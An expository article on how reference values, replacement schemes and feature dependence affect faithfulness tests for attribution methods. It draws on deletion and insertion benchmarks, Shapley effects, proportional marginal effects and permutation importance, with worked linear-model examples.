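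Changing one feature's reference value can also change the scores of other features. In the loan example, years in the job received the highest attribution, 20 points, when its reference value was 2. If we instead compare the applicant with someone who has also spent 6 years in the job but is otherwise average, years in the job receives 0 points and drops to last place. Income interacts with years in the job, so its score rises from 8 points to 12, which is now the highest.

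Both sets of scores are valid. One explains why the applicant scored higher than the average applicant, and the other explains why they scored higher than an equally settled applicant. A lender can say which comparison it intends and defend that choice. A reference for photographs is harder to defend, because few people want to know why a model scores a picture of a dog differently from a black rectangle. Testers use black, grey or blur only to remove information, and they would like the result not to depend on which they choose.

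### Two propositions about linear models

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, generalize the conflict between zero and noise. For a linear model, common attribution methods reduce to simple formulas, so we can work out which of them a deletion test will favour:

| Method | Score of feature i | Scores in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (the gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | w_i | 3 and 1 |
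| Gradient × input, occlusion, integrated gradients | proportional to w_i · x_i | 0.3 and 2 |
| RISE | w_i · x_i / 2 plus a constant | 1.3 and 2.15 |

Their first proposition covers the case where the reference value is zero. The methods in the last two rows then minimize the deletion area, because removing feature i lowers every later output by w_i · x_i, so the area is smallest when the largest reductions come first. In the example, removing the second feature first gives outputs of 2.3, 0.3 and 0, which sum to 2.6. Saliency starts with the first feature instead, which gives outputs of 2.3, 2 and 0, which sum to 4.3.

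According to the second proposition, saliency and SmoothGrad are optimal if the tester adds noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. As written, this is wrong for the deletion area. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, and starting with the largest weight gives the largest area instead of the smallest. In the example, the saliency order gives average outputs of 2.3, 3.8 and 4.3, while the opposite order gives 2.3, 2.8 and 4.3. The proposition holds for positive weights if the tester measures the absolute change in output. With noise that averages zero, it also holds for negative weights, ranked by their absolute size.

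Despite this slip, the main conclusion stands. Even for a model whose behavior can be read directly from its weights, the choice of reference determines which family of methods scores best.

### Eleven ways to erase part of a photograph

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with over 2,000 validation images from the ImageNet collection. They compared eleven reference values:

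- a single colour: zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or the mean colour of the image
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the image with the magnitudes or phases of its Fourier transform scrambled

On ResNet50, the ranking of the methods by deletion score changed greatly from one reference to another, while the ranking by insertion score was much more stable. On a vision transformer, deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and insertion rankings were somewhat less stable than on ResNet50.

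The stability of insertion is not necessarily a good sign. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of reference values, which is unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues suggest that the test rewards the methods that make the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps, so their ranking stays the same whatever the reference. They measured how far an altered image was from the training data by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features.

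They marked the steps that supply 80 per cent of the area under each curve and found that the images at these steps were mostly out of distribution for insertion and mostly close to the training data for deletion. They report this as 80 per cent of the insertion score coming from out-of-distribution images and 80 per cent of the deletion score coming from images close to the training data, but 80 per cent is the cut-off they chose. Some of this contrast follows from the shape of the curves. A good insertion curve rises while most of the image is still missing, so much of its area comes from those steps, whereas a good deletion curve gets most of its area before much of the image has been removed.

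### A blank image for each model

For Picard and colleagues, a good reference removes information and keeps the image close to the training data. They measure the information removed by the fall in the network's class scores (its outputs before conversion to probabilities). None of the existing references met both criteria. Those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

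An image that looks empty to a person may still lead a network to predict a particular class. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 images made up only of reference values, it confidently assigned several of them to a class.

Filling the gap with realistic content has a different drawback, which is that it can restore the feature that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful attribution marks the snow. An inpainting model, which fills in missing regions to match their surroundings, will replace the snow with more snow. The classifier's output for "husky" will hardly fall, so the faithful attribution will get a poor score. Picard and colleagues therefore argue that the replacement should not depend on the image.

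One proposal is to make the reference image depend on the model. The method searches for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final class scores come almost entirely from the network's bias terms. To keep the image fairly natural, it fixes the frequency magnitudes at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases. The resulting images differed widely among nine ImageNet models. On ResNet50, this reference achieved a better trade-off than existing references.

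That result is largely to be expected, because the search optimizes almost directly for both criteria. Zero activations contribute little to the class scores, and they also limit the distance to the nearest training image. Picard and colleagues did not show that the new reference ranks attribution methods more accurately. Most steps of a deletion test use mixtures of the photograph and the reference, and a reference that is neutral by itself may not be neutral as a patch in the middle of a photograph.

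### Averaging over references

The simplest response to disagreement is to average the results over several references. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a study of image attribution, averages all its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred references. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses a single fixed reference for each test, zero for deletion and blur for insertion.

In a linear model, averaging over references does not reduce the dependence on the choice of reference. Each output on a deletion curve is a linear function of the reference values, so averaging the areas over three references gives the same result as one test with the average of the three. Suppose a tester adds a second reference, (−2, 2), to the zero reference in the two-feature example. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 0.3 with the zero reference and by 6.3 with the new one. Removing the second lowers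 it by 2 and 0. The averages are 3.3 for the first feature and 1 for the second, so adding the reference moves the first feature ahead of the second.

In a nonlinear model, averaging over references can reduce the influence of any one of them, but the list of references still acts as an input distribution that somebody has to choose. The average also hides disagreement between references, since a method that ranks first with black and last with blur may get the same score as one that is mediocre with both.

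*Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) had already found such differences with ABELE, the method it introduced. ABELE was among the best methods on several datasets when the masked pixels were white or grey, but with black masks it was only average on pictures of clothing and did badly on handwritten digits. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* treats the freedom to choose settings as a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and shows that seemingly innocent changes can greatly alter an evaluation's outcome. It recommends ranking across settings. Ranks stop a reference that produces unusually large effects from dominating the average, as (−2, 2) does above, but a researcher can still influence the result by choosing which settings to include.

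### Combining insertion and deletion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a score that would not need averaging. They combined five replacements, four different numbers of image patches and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 test set-ups, and used these to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The replacements were the mean colour, patches from random training images, colours taken from the image itself, simple inpainting, and inpainting with a diffusion model (an image generator).

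Across the 40 set-ups, removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first, which traces the insertion curve backwards, produced 23. For example, when the most important patches were removed first, integrated gradients ranked ahead of saliency if the replacements were patches from training images, but behind it if they came from diffusion inpainting. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote any method by picking the set-up in which it does best.

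They traced much of the disagreement to how fast the output falls when patches are removed in random order. If the output falls almost at once, no attribution can make it fall much faster, so deletion hardly separates good methods from bad ones. If the output stays high, removing the least important patches first cannot keep it much higher. The choice of replacement had the largest effect on this random-order curve, with a typical spread of 0.19 in its average height, compared with 0.07 for the number of patches, 0.06 for the model and 0.04 for the shape of the patches.

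The effect of the replacement still depended on the model. The two versions of ResNet50 had the same architecture, but one was trained with a newer procedure that heavily altered the training images. That version had apparently learned to ignore patches of constant colour, and it still recognized images after mean-coloured patches covered most of each image. A grey square that only removes information from one network can therefore also distort the predictions of another.

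Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting the deletion area from the area for the reverse order, and call the difference the symmetric relevance gain. This is insertion minus deletion with the same reference for both curves, so the random-order curve cancels out. With this measure, the number of different rankings fell to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods they tested, the variance across set-ups fell from more than 0.01 on either one-sided measure to 0.0005.

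Picard and colleagues later tested the combined measure on 12 attribution methods with 10 references and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that Blücher and colleagues got stable rankings by leaving out the references that remove the most information. The larger number of methods may also have added to the instability, since more methods sit next to each other in the ranking and can swap places.

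The linear model shows why the measure cannot work in general. For n features, the combined score is

sum over features of (n + 1 − 2 × position) × w_i × (x_i − r_i)

The combined score no longer includes the random-order curve, but it still depends on the reference value r_i. In the two-feature example, the order that scores best starts with the second feature when the reference is zero and with the first feature when the reference is (−2, 2). The combined score corrects for references that make the whole test too harsh or too lenient, but not for references that change which features matter. The first kind of reference seems to have caused much of the disagreement in Blücher and colleagues' set-ups.

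### When the method and the test share a reference

Some attribution methods also use reference values, which gives them an advantage if the test uses the same ones. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, the test replaced removed features using simple inpainting. Shapley values calculated with the same inpainting scored 0.47, and those calculated with the mean colour scored 0.40. Both still beat the best method of any other type, which scored 0.35.

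*DECAF* (You, 2026) reports a much larger effect. One set of its scores comes from a form of occlusion applied to parts of an image. On FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with separable parts, these scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the results of a test that removed the parts in the same way. The correlation was only 0.32 when the test painted over the parts or replaced them with background texture. The 0.91 is close to circular because the test repeats the measurement that produced the scores.

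The same study compared KernelSHAP with several other methods. KernelSHAP did best on ImageNet photographs, with a correlation of 0.45, but that test deleted patches in exactly the way KernelSHAP does, so the study lists it separately in the ImageNet comparison. On FunnyBirds, where the test used different replacements, KernelSHAP scored 0.30 and fell behind several methods it had beaten on ImageNet. The images also differed, so the change of replacement may not explain the whole drop.

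### Controlling how much remains

Two tests can use the same reference value and still remove different amounts of the input. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for language models. These tests, introduced by Zhao and Shan, use attribution scores between 0 and 1 as probabilities. For soft sufficiency, the tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the numerical representations of the other words with zeros. For soft comprehensiveness, the tester removes each word with a probability equal to its score. The tester then compares the model's next-word predictions before and after removal.

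A method can do well on both tests simply by giving high scores. It keeps more words when the aim is to preserve the prediction, and removes more when the aim is to disrupt it. Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Scores from | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing (removes one word at a time) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
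| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's own method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat every established method because they kept about four times as many words as the gradient methods. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected fraction of the words. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. With this correction, random scores came last on soft sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, for both Llama and Mistral, a second language model.

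The correction equalizes the number of words but not how sharply a method distinguishes between them. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives each word half that score. At π = 0.5, the correction leaves the first method's scores unchanged and changes the second's to about 0.70, 0.54 and 0.26. Attributions with the same proportions therefore still produce different tests, unless the tester first puts them on a common scale.

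On corrected soft comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight other methods on Llama. Grad-ELLM had the highest average, 0.92, but only because of one question-answering dataset where scores reached 2.4. On the other four datasets it averaged 0.55, slightly below value zeroing and plain attention weights, which both averaged 0.57.

Holding the model's attention pattern fixed also had a large effect. In a language model, attention determines how much each word draws on the others, and removing words normally changes this pattern. When Huang and Chan kept the pattern from the original text, Grad-ELLM fell from first place to seventh of nine on the same measure. They argue that letting the pattern change measures the model's full reaction to a removal, while fixing it measures what the words contribute when attention stays the same.

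### The same end points by a different route

A test's result can change even when its starting and ending inputs stay the same. You's experiment examines this with pairs of photographs that show the same object against different backgrounds. Both photographs start as the same blurred image and become clear in nine steps. At each step, the experiment measures the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. The final difference shows how the change of background affects the model's output once both photographs are clear.

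DECAF sorts the differences at all steps into three components. If the final difference is large enough to count, differences in the same direction as the final one are *evidence* and those in the opposite direction are *contradiction*. If the final difference is negligible, all the differences are *fragility*. The components add up to the total response, which is the average absolute difference.

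One experiment compared two routes between the same end points, one in which the whole image sharpened gradually and one in which it appeared patch by patch. Across 72 image classifiers, the patch route raised both the total response and contradiction by a factor of about 1.8. Fragility more than quadrupled, while evidence hardly changed. Most of the extra response was therefore not evidence of a lasting effect of the background.

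The route also changed which models appeared to react most to backgrounds. Rankings by total response correlated at only 0.17 between the two routes when the new background came from a random class, and at 0.26 when it came from a fixed neighbouring class. Rankings by evidence correlated at 0.86 and 0.77, respectively. The result did not depend on how ties in the patch order were broken, and the main pattern held when the threshold for a negligible final difference changed.

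These experiments ranked models by their response to backgrounds, so they do not measure how much changing the route would reorder attribution methods. Evidence is also partly stable by construction, because the final difference is the same on both routes and determines which responses count. If only stability mattered, a tester could use the final difference alone, because changing the route does not affect it.

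## What does importance mean when features depend on one another?

A tester who replaces a feature with values from the data has to decide whether those values should fit the rest of the input. Suppose that loan applicants with high incomes also tend to have high savings. To remove a high earner's savings, the tester can draw savings from all applicants (marginal replacement) or only from applicants with similar incomes (conditional replacement). The two methods can give different importance scores, and more data or computing power will not remove the difference. To see why, assume that we know the model's output exactly for every possible input, which rules out the errors learned models make on unusual inputs as the cause.

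### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Let f = X1, where X1 and X2 are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. The model never uses X2. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive the indices for any correlation, and for 0.9 their formulas give the first, second and last rows of this table:

| Measure | X1 | X2 | Sum |
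|---|---|---|---|
| Closed index of the single input | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| Total index, conditional replacement | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Total index, marginal replacement | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 1 |

Someone who knows only X2 would predict 0.9 · X2 for the output. This prediction has variance 0.81, so X2 has a closed index of 0.81 although the model ignores it. Once X2 is known, X1 still has variance 0.19, which is its total index if we redraw X1 from its distribution given X2. If we instead redraw X1 from its overall distribution, regardless of X2, half the average squared change in output is 1. Redrawing X2 in either way never changes the output.

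Subtracting the first-order index from the conditional total index no longer gives the share due to interactions, since the result for X1 is negative (0.19 − 1 = −0.81).

### Why the variance no longer splits

The functional ANOVA builds its components from conditional averages. For this model, the component for X1 is X1 and the component for X2 is 0.9 · X2. The interaction component must then be −0.9 · X2 so that the three components sum to the model's output. The last two components cancel each other, and neither appears in the model. The variances of the three components add up to 2.62, while the output's variance is 1. Owen and Prieur show that the same thing happens with any linear function of two correlated normal inputs.

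*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) represents the explained variance of a linear model as two overlapping areas. In our example, 0.19 belongs to X1 alone, nothing belongs to X2 alone, and the overlap is 0.81. Adding up the first-order indices counts the overlap twice, while adding up the conditional total indices leaves it out.

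The overlap can be negative, which limits the picture. If f = X1 + X2 and the correlation is −0.5, the output has variance 1 and each input alone explains 0.25, so the overlap is 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. Interactions also make it negative, since two inputs that matter only together explain nothing separately. Redundant information and interactions can therefore cancel out in the overlap.

Iooss and Prieur study f = X1 + X2 · X3, where all three inputs are normal with variance 1, and X1 and X3 are correlated. When that correlation is about 0.71, X3's first-order and total indices are both 0.25. With independent inputs, equal indices would mean that X3 takes part in no interaction, but here X3 affects the output only through its interaction with X2. Its Shapley effect is 0.29, higher than both indices, which is also impossible with independent inputs.

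### Reporting two indices

One response is to keep the first-order and total indices and interpret them differently. Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah, in *Global sensitivity analysis of models with correlated inputs and models with constraints*, start from an identity that holds for any dependence:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | X_i]) + E[Var(f | X_i)]

The definitions of the indices stay the same, but the analyst must redraw inputs from their conditional distributions. If a model sums three inputs and two of them are correlated, the total indices of those two fall to 0 as their correlation approaches 1 or −1, even though both still have a weight of 1. A total index of 0 now means that an input is redundant given the others, so an analyst can safely drop either of two identical inputs but not both.

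Iooss and Prieur take X2's closed index of 0.81 and total index of 0 in our example to mean that X2 is important only because of its correlation with X1. *Non-parametric methods for global sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* develops indices that separate an input's independent contribution from the contribution it shares with other inputs. *Polynomial chaos expansion for sensitivity analysis of model output with dependent inputs* argues that this distinction applies to every global sensitivity measure, not just those based on variance.

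### Sharing the overlap

Analysts who want one number per input can divide the overlap. Art Owen proposed the Shapley effect for independent inputs, and Song, Nelson and Staum extended it to dependent ones in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. The Shapley effect splits the overlap equally, so X1 gets 0.19 + 0.405 = 0.595 and X2 gets 0.405. The effects are never negative and always add up to 1.

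Owen and Prieur defend the equal split with an extreme case, f = 1,000,000 · X1 + X2, where X1 is always a million times X2. The two inputs have equal Shapley effects despite their very different weights. They consider this reasonable because the output can be written as a function of either input alone.

The argument is weaker when the correlation is imperfect. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, use the f = X1 example to illustrate what they call "Shapley's joke", in which an input that the model does not use receives a share of the variance. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the example of X1 + X2 + 0.001 · X3, where X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 and a Shapley effect of 0.20. They also point out that if p inputs are perfectly correlated,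 each receives 1/p, so adding useless copies of an input reduces its importance. Hirono and Goda (2026), in *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs*, note that the Shapley effect does not separate the contributions of interaction and dependence to an input's share, and Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list this among its limitations.

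Herin and colleagues' alternative, the proportional marginal effect (PME), also averages an input's added contribution over orders, but it gives the orders unequal weights that depend on the total indices. With two inputs, the result simplifies to

PME_i = T_i / (T_1 + T_2)

In our example this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. In Cho and Joseph's example, X3's share falls from 0.20 to less than a millionth. Herin and colleagues prove that, if no input is an exact function of the others, inputs the model doesn't need receive 0 and all others receive a positive share.

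That condition matters because, for f = X1, the PME of X2 is 0 at every correlation below 1, but at exactly 1 the inputs are interchangeable and each gets half of the variance. Near that point, small estimation errors can have a large effect. At a correlation of 0.99, the total index of X1 is about 0.02, so if an analyst estimates the total index of X2 at 0.01 instead of 0, X2 gets a third of the variance. Cho and Joseph deal with noisy data by first selecting the inputs needed to predict the output, then calculating PMEs for those and setting the rest to 0. Their proof assumes that there is a single smallest set of sufficient inputs, which again rules out exact duplicates.

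Herin and colleagues also tried both measures on a simulated robot arm with eight strongly dependent inputs. The most important input, the length of the first segment, had a Shapley effect of 35 per cent and a PME of 48 per cent. One of the angles ranked third by Shapley effect and second by PME. They consider PME's more uneven shares an advantage for ranking inputs, but nobody knows the correct shares for this model, so PME's ranking may not be more accurate. They recommend using both measures because an input with a positive Shapley effect and a PME of 0 matters only through its correlation with others.

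### Decomposing the function instead

Another approach is to relax the ANOVA's requirement that all components be uncorrelated. The generalised functional ANOVA requires only that each component be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group of its own inputs, so an interaction between X1 and X2 cannot contain anything that X1 or X2 could explain alone. For f = X1, the component for X1 is the whole function and the spurious terms disappear.

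Until recently, there was no general formula for the components in this definition. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for categorical inputs with any form of dependence. The decomposition is unique if every combination of categories has a positive probability. If two yes-or-no features, X1 and X2, always agree, two of the four combinations never occur. X1 and X2 are then the same function on the data, and the formula cannot determine which of them deserves the credit.

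*Generalized Functional ANOVA*, by the same group, proves a corresponding result for continuous inputs. The inputs must lie in a bounded box, and their joint density must stay between two positive constants throughout it. The proof builds each component from polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved. When we average the product of such a term and any function of fewer of those inputs, the density cancels and the polynomials integrate to zero, so the two are uncorrelated, as required. Computing the decomposition then becomes a regression problem.

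The normal distribution does not meet these conditions, because it is unbounded and its density approaches zero. If we cut off both inputs at −3 and 3, the conditions hold and the theorem assigns f = X1 entirely to X1. But because the inputs are strongly dependent, the density at the corner where X1 = 3 and X2 = −3 is below 10^−39, so estimates that divide by it would be useless there.

The generalised components depend on the data as well as the model. With independent inputs of mean 0, the product X1 · X2 is entirely an interaction. When the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the single-input components account for about 99 per cent of the product's variance. Each of these components is roughly half the square of its input, because the product of two nearly equal numbers is close to the average of their squares.

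Turning the components into shares of variance causes a further problem. The usual method adds each component's covariances with the others to its own variance, then divides by the output variance. For f = 3 · X1 + X2 with a correlation of −0.5, the output variance is 7 and the share of X2 is (1 − 1.5)/7, or −0.07. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model does not use would score 0 and rank above X2.

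### True to the model or true to the data?

Attribution researchers have the same disagreement about single predictions. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) makes the link to sensitivity analysis explicit. A Shapley value for one prediction depends on the average output when only some features are known, and this average can be conditional or marginal. The variances of the conditional averages across the population are used to compute the Shapley effects. Marginal averages give the same values if the features are independent, but not in general.

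For the input X1 = 1 and X2 = 1.5, the output of f = X1 is 1. With marginal replacement, the Shapley values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. With conditional replacement, the expected output given X2 alone is 1.35, and the Shapley values are 0.325 for X1 and 0.675 for X2, so X2 gets about two-thirds of the credit even though the model ignores it.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls the two positions "true to the model" and "true to the data", citing a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal replacement on causal grounds, because we can set a program's inputs independently even when the quantities they represent are related. Changing X2 does not change this model's output, so X2 should get no credit. Sarpong and Commey consider marginal replacement the natural approach for debugging a model or discovering how it works. It also suits a lender who must state the factors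 actually considered. If the model never uses an applicant's postcode, the lender should not give the postcode as a reason for a denial merely because it is correlated with income.

The best argument for conditional replacement comes from models that differ in form but make nearly the same predictions. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.99, the models f = X1 and g = X2 give almost the same output for nearly everyone. Marginal attributions give all the credit to X1 in the first model and to X2 in the second. The conditional Shapley effects are 0.51 for X1 and 0.49 for X2 in the first model and the reverse in the second, which better reflects how little the models differ in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) argues that conditional replacement is appropriate when the question is which features carry information about the prediction in the population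 that produced the data.

Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland also say marginal replacement can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. For example, the model 10 · X1 − 9 · X2 gives 1.5 when both inputs are 1.5, and the marginal Shapley values are 15 and −13.5. At a correlation of 0.99, the conditional values are about 0.89 and 0.61. A defender of marginal replacement would reply that the large numbers are correct because the model subtracts one large term from another. Frye and colleagues instead restrict replacements to values that are plausible given the known features.

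The choice between marginal and conditional attributions can matter when checking a model for discrimination. Suppose a model does not use applicants' sex but relies on a close proxy. Marginal attributions correctly give sex a score of 0 because the model does not use it, but that score could mislead a regulator who wants to know whether predictions differ between men and women. Conditional attributions reveal the association, but they can give nearly the same scores to a model that uses sex directly, so they cannot show whether removing sex from the inputs would change the predictions.

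Partial solutions exist when the relation between features is known. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model that uses two columns of a table, one of which determines the other. When the calculation accounts for this dependence, half of the derived column's marginal attribution moves to the column that determines it.

The name "SHAP" can refer to either the conditional or the marginal version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and traces it to the paper that introduced SHAP, whereas Borgonovo and colleagues state that SHAP uses marginal averages. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for decision trees, use marginal replacement by default. Conditional replacement is harder to implement because the analyst usually has to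 estimate the conditional distributions. Marginal replacement may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every absent feature independently, though these ratings are not evidence of its accuracy.

If faithfulness means describing the model accurately, and we know the model's output for every input, then marginal replacement is easier to justify than conditional replacement. A conditional attribution mixes facts about the model with facts about the population, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot separate them. It can still be a valid answer to a question about the population.

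### Testing one definition with the other

A faithfulness test also has to replace features, so the tester must take a side in this dispute. Suppose the tester averages the output over many replacement values for the earlier input (1, 1.5). With marginal replacement, removing X1 lowers the average output from 1 to 0. With conditional replacement, removing X1 raises it to 1.35, because X1 tends to be higher than 1 when X2 is 1.5. Under both methods, removing X2 changes nothing, and removing both features gives 0.

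The table compares the marginal attribution, (1, 0), with the conditional one, (0.325, 0.675), on both versions of four tests. The forecast error is an average over the three possible removals, and the correlation uses all four masks.

| Test | Marginal test, marginal attribution | Marginal test, conditional attribution | Conditional test, marginal attribution | Conditional test, conditional attribution |
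|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum along deletion curve (lower is better) | 1 | 2 | 2.35 | 2 |
| Sum along insertion curve (higher is better) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.35 |
| Mean squared forecast error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Squared correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Each attribution beats the other on all four tests that use its own kind of replacement. Both attributions are exact, so the difference in scores comes from their definitions. On forecast error, this pattern holds for every input where X2 is not 0. The curves are less consistent. At (1, 1), for example, both attributions rank X1 first, so they score the same.

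Even on its own test, the conditional attribution has a squared correlation of only 0.55. No other pair of scores can do better, even though the model is linear and so has no interactions. Under conditional replacement, knowing X1 makes X2 uninformative, so the effects of restoring the two features do not add up. Dependence between features can therefore lower the additive ceiling, as interactions do, and a low ceiling under conditional replacement does not show that the model itself has interactions.

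Using the same replacement for the attribution and the test removes the penalty, but it also favors attributions computed with that replacement, as You and Blücher and colleagues observed with shared reference values. The comparison is fairer between attributions meant to measure the same thing, such as two estimates of conditional Shapley values.

Tests that retrain the model correspond to conditional replacement, although they draw no replacement values. Cho and Joseph note that the unnormalised total index of the removed inputs, under conditional replacement, equals the smallest mean squared error achievable from the remaining inputs. Suppose the training labels equal f = X1 and the tester masks X1 throughout the data. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, a well-trained new model would explain 81 per cent of the variance using X2. At a correlation of 0.99 it would explain 98 per cent,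 so X1 would appear to hardly matter, even though the original model uses only X1.

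## Do off-manifold inputs invalidate the tests?

Marginal replacement can separate the features a model uses from those that merely correlate with them, but it runs the model on inputs that may never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling either column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men. *Variable importance without impossible data* adds the example of people who finished high school before they were born. Fixed reference values can be just as unrealistic. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, includes "black" and "white" masks set ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of any image in its test set.

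Such inputs are *off-manifold*, meaning they lie outside the thin region of input space that real data fill (the manifold). A trained model still returns a number for them, but it is extrapolating, because no nearby training example constrained that number. Sarpong and Commey call this behaviour "extrapolation, not interpretation".

### Simulators and learned models

A river flood simulator calculates water levels from equations that its builders intend to hold over the whole range of inputs they specify. An unusual combination of flow and riverbed roughness still describes a river, so someone can defend or correct the output. Training, by contrast, constrains a learned model only where there are data. Suppose two features, X1 and X2, were equal in every training record. The functions X1, X2 and 10 · X1 − 9 · X2 would then fit the data equally well, but at the point (1, 0) they give 1, 0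 and 10. The learning algorithm and chance determine which function training produces.

Equations also fail outside the conditions they were written for, and sensitivity analysts often replace a slow simulator with a fast learned approximation, which extrapolates no more reliably than any other learned model. But they can check doubtful points by running the simulator itself, whereas a lender cannot find out whether an applicant with an impossible combination of features would have repaid the loan. Sensitivity analysis therefore offers less ready-made help with extrapolation than with interactions or input ranges.

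### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and Mentch studied extrapolation with data they generated themselves:

Y = X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 + X5 + 0 · X6 + 0.5 · X7 + 0.8 · X8 + 1.2 · X9 + 1.5 · X10 + a little noise

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1. All are independent except X1 and X2, which have a correlation of 0.9 in one version. Hooker and Mentch trained a linear regression, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network on 2,000 records, and repeated this 50 times. They measured *permutation importance*, the increase in prediction error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records. This is marginal replacement applied to a whole dataset.

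With independent features, all three models ranked the features by their coefficients. When X1 and X2 were correlated, the linear regression kept this order, but the forest and the network ranked X1 and X2 above X3, X4 and X5, which have the same coefficient, and often above X9, which has a larger one. More data helped only partly. In a variant where X1 and X2 had coefficients of 0.8, their correct average rank was 4, counting up from the least important feature. Under strong correlation, their average rank fell as the sample grew to 5,000 records, but never below 5.

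Forests and networks make different errors on off-manifold inputs. For example, a forest might have two trees and two features, X1 and X2, that are nearly equal in every record. One tree predicts 1 if X1 exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the other applies the same rule to X2. The trees agree on almost all real data, but at the shuffled point (0.9, 0.1) they disagree, and the forest predicts 0.5. Shuffling X2 therefore changes the predictions even if X2 has no effect on the outcome. Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in forests trained on Y = X1 plus noise. Near the data, the predictions depended almost entirely on X1, but away from the data they depended on both features.

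The networks were erratic rather than biased. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind and found that their predictions differed sharply from one another away from the data. Permutation importance squares the errors, so these fluctuations do not cancel. If a network's output at shuffled points contains a random error with mean 0 and variance v, unrelated to everything else, the measured importance rises by v.

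These simulations are strong evidence against using permutation importance to learn which features drive an outcome, but weaker evidence against using it to describe a model, because Hooker and Mentch took the formula that generated the data as the truth. The two-tree forest does use X2, so an explanation that gives X2 half the credit describes the forest correctly. Likewise, a network's fluctuations are part of what that network computes, although another network trained on the same data would fluctuate differently.

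### Permutation importance as a total index

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, connect permutation importance to the total index. Let X′ be the input X with feature j redrawn. With squared error as the loss, the importance of feature j is

importance = E[(Y − f(X′))²] − E[(Y − f(X))²]

If the model predicts perfectly, Y equals f(X), so the second term is 0 and the first is E[(f(X) − f(X′))²]. Jansen's formula divides half of this average by the output variance to get the total index, so permutation importance is twice the total index times the output variance. Conditional redrawing gives the conditional total index, and ordinary shuffling gives the marginal one. The result also holds when the outcome contains noise, provided f(X) is the outcome's true mean given X, because the noise adds the same amount to both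 terms and cancels.

Borgonovo and colleagues used this identity to calculate the correct values for Hooker and Mentch's formula. For X1 and X2, the importance under conditional redrawing falls from 0.1667 with independent features to 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. (These figures come from sampling. An exact calculation gives 0.0339, and the values reported for the eight independent features, which the correlation cannot affect, rise by about 5 per cent.)

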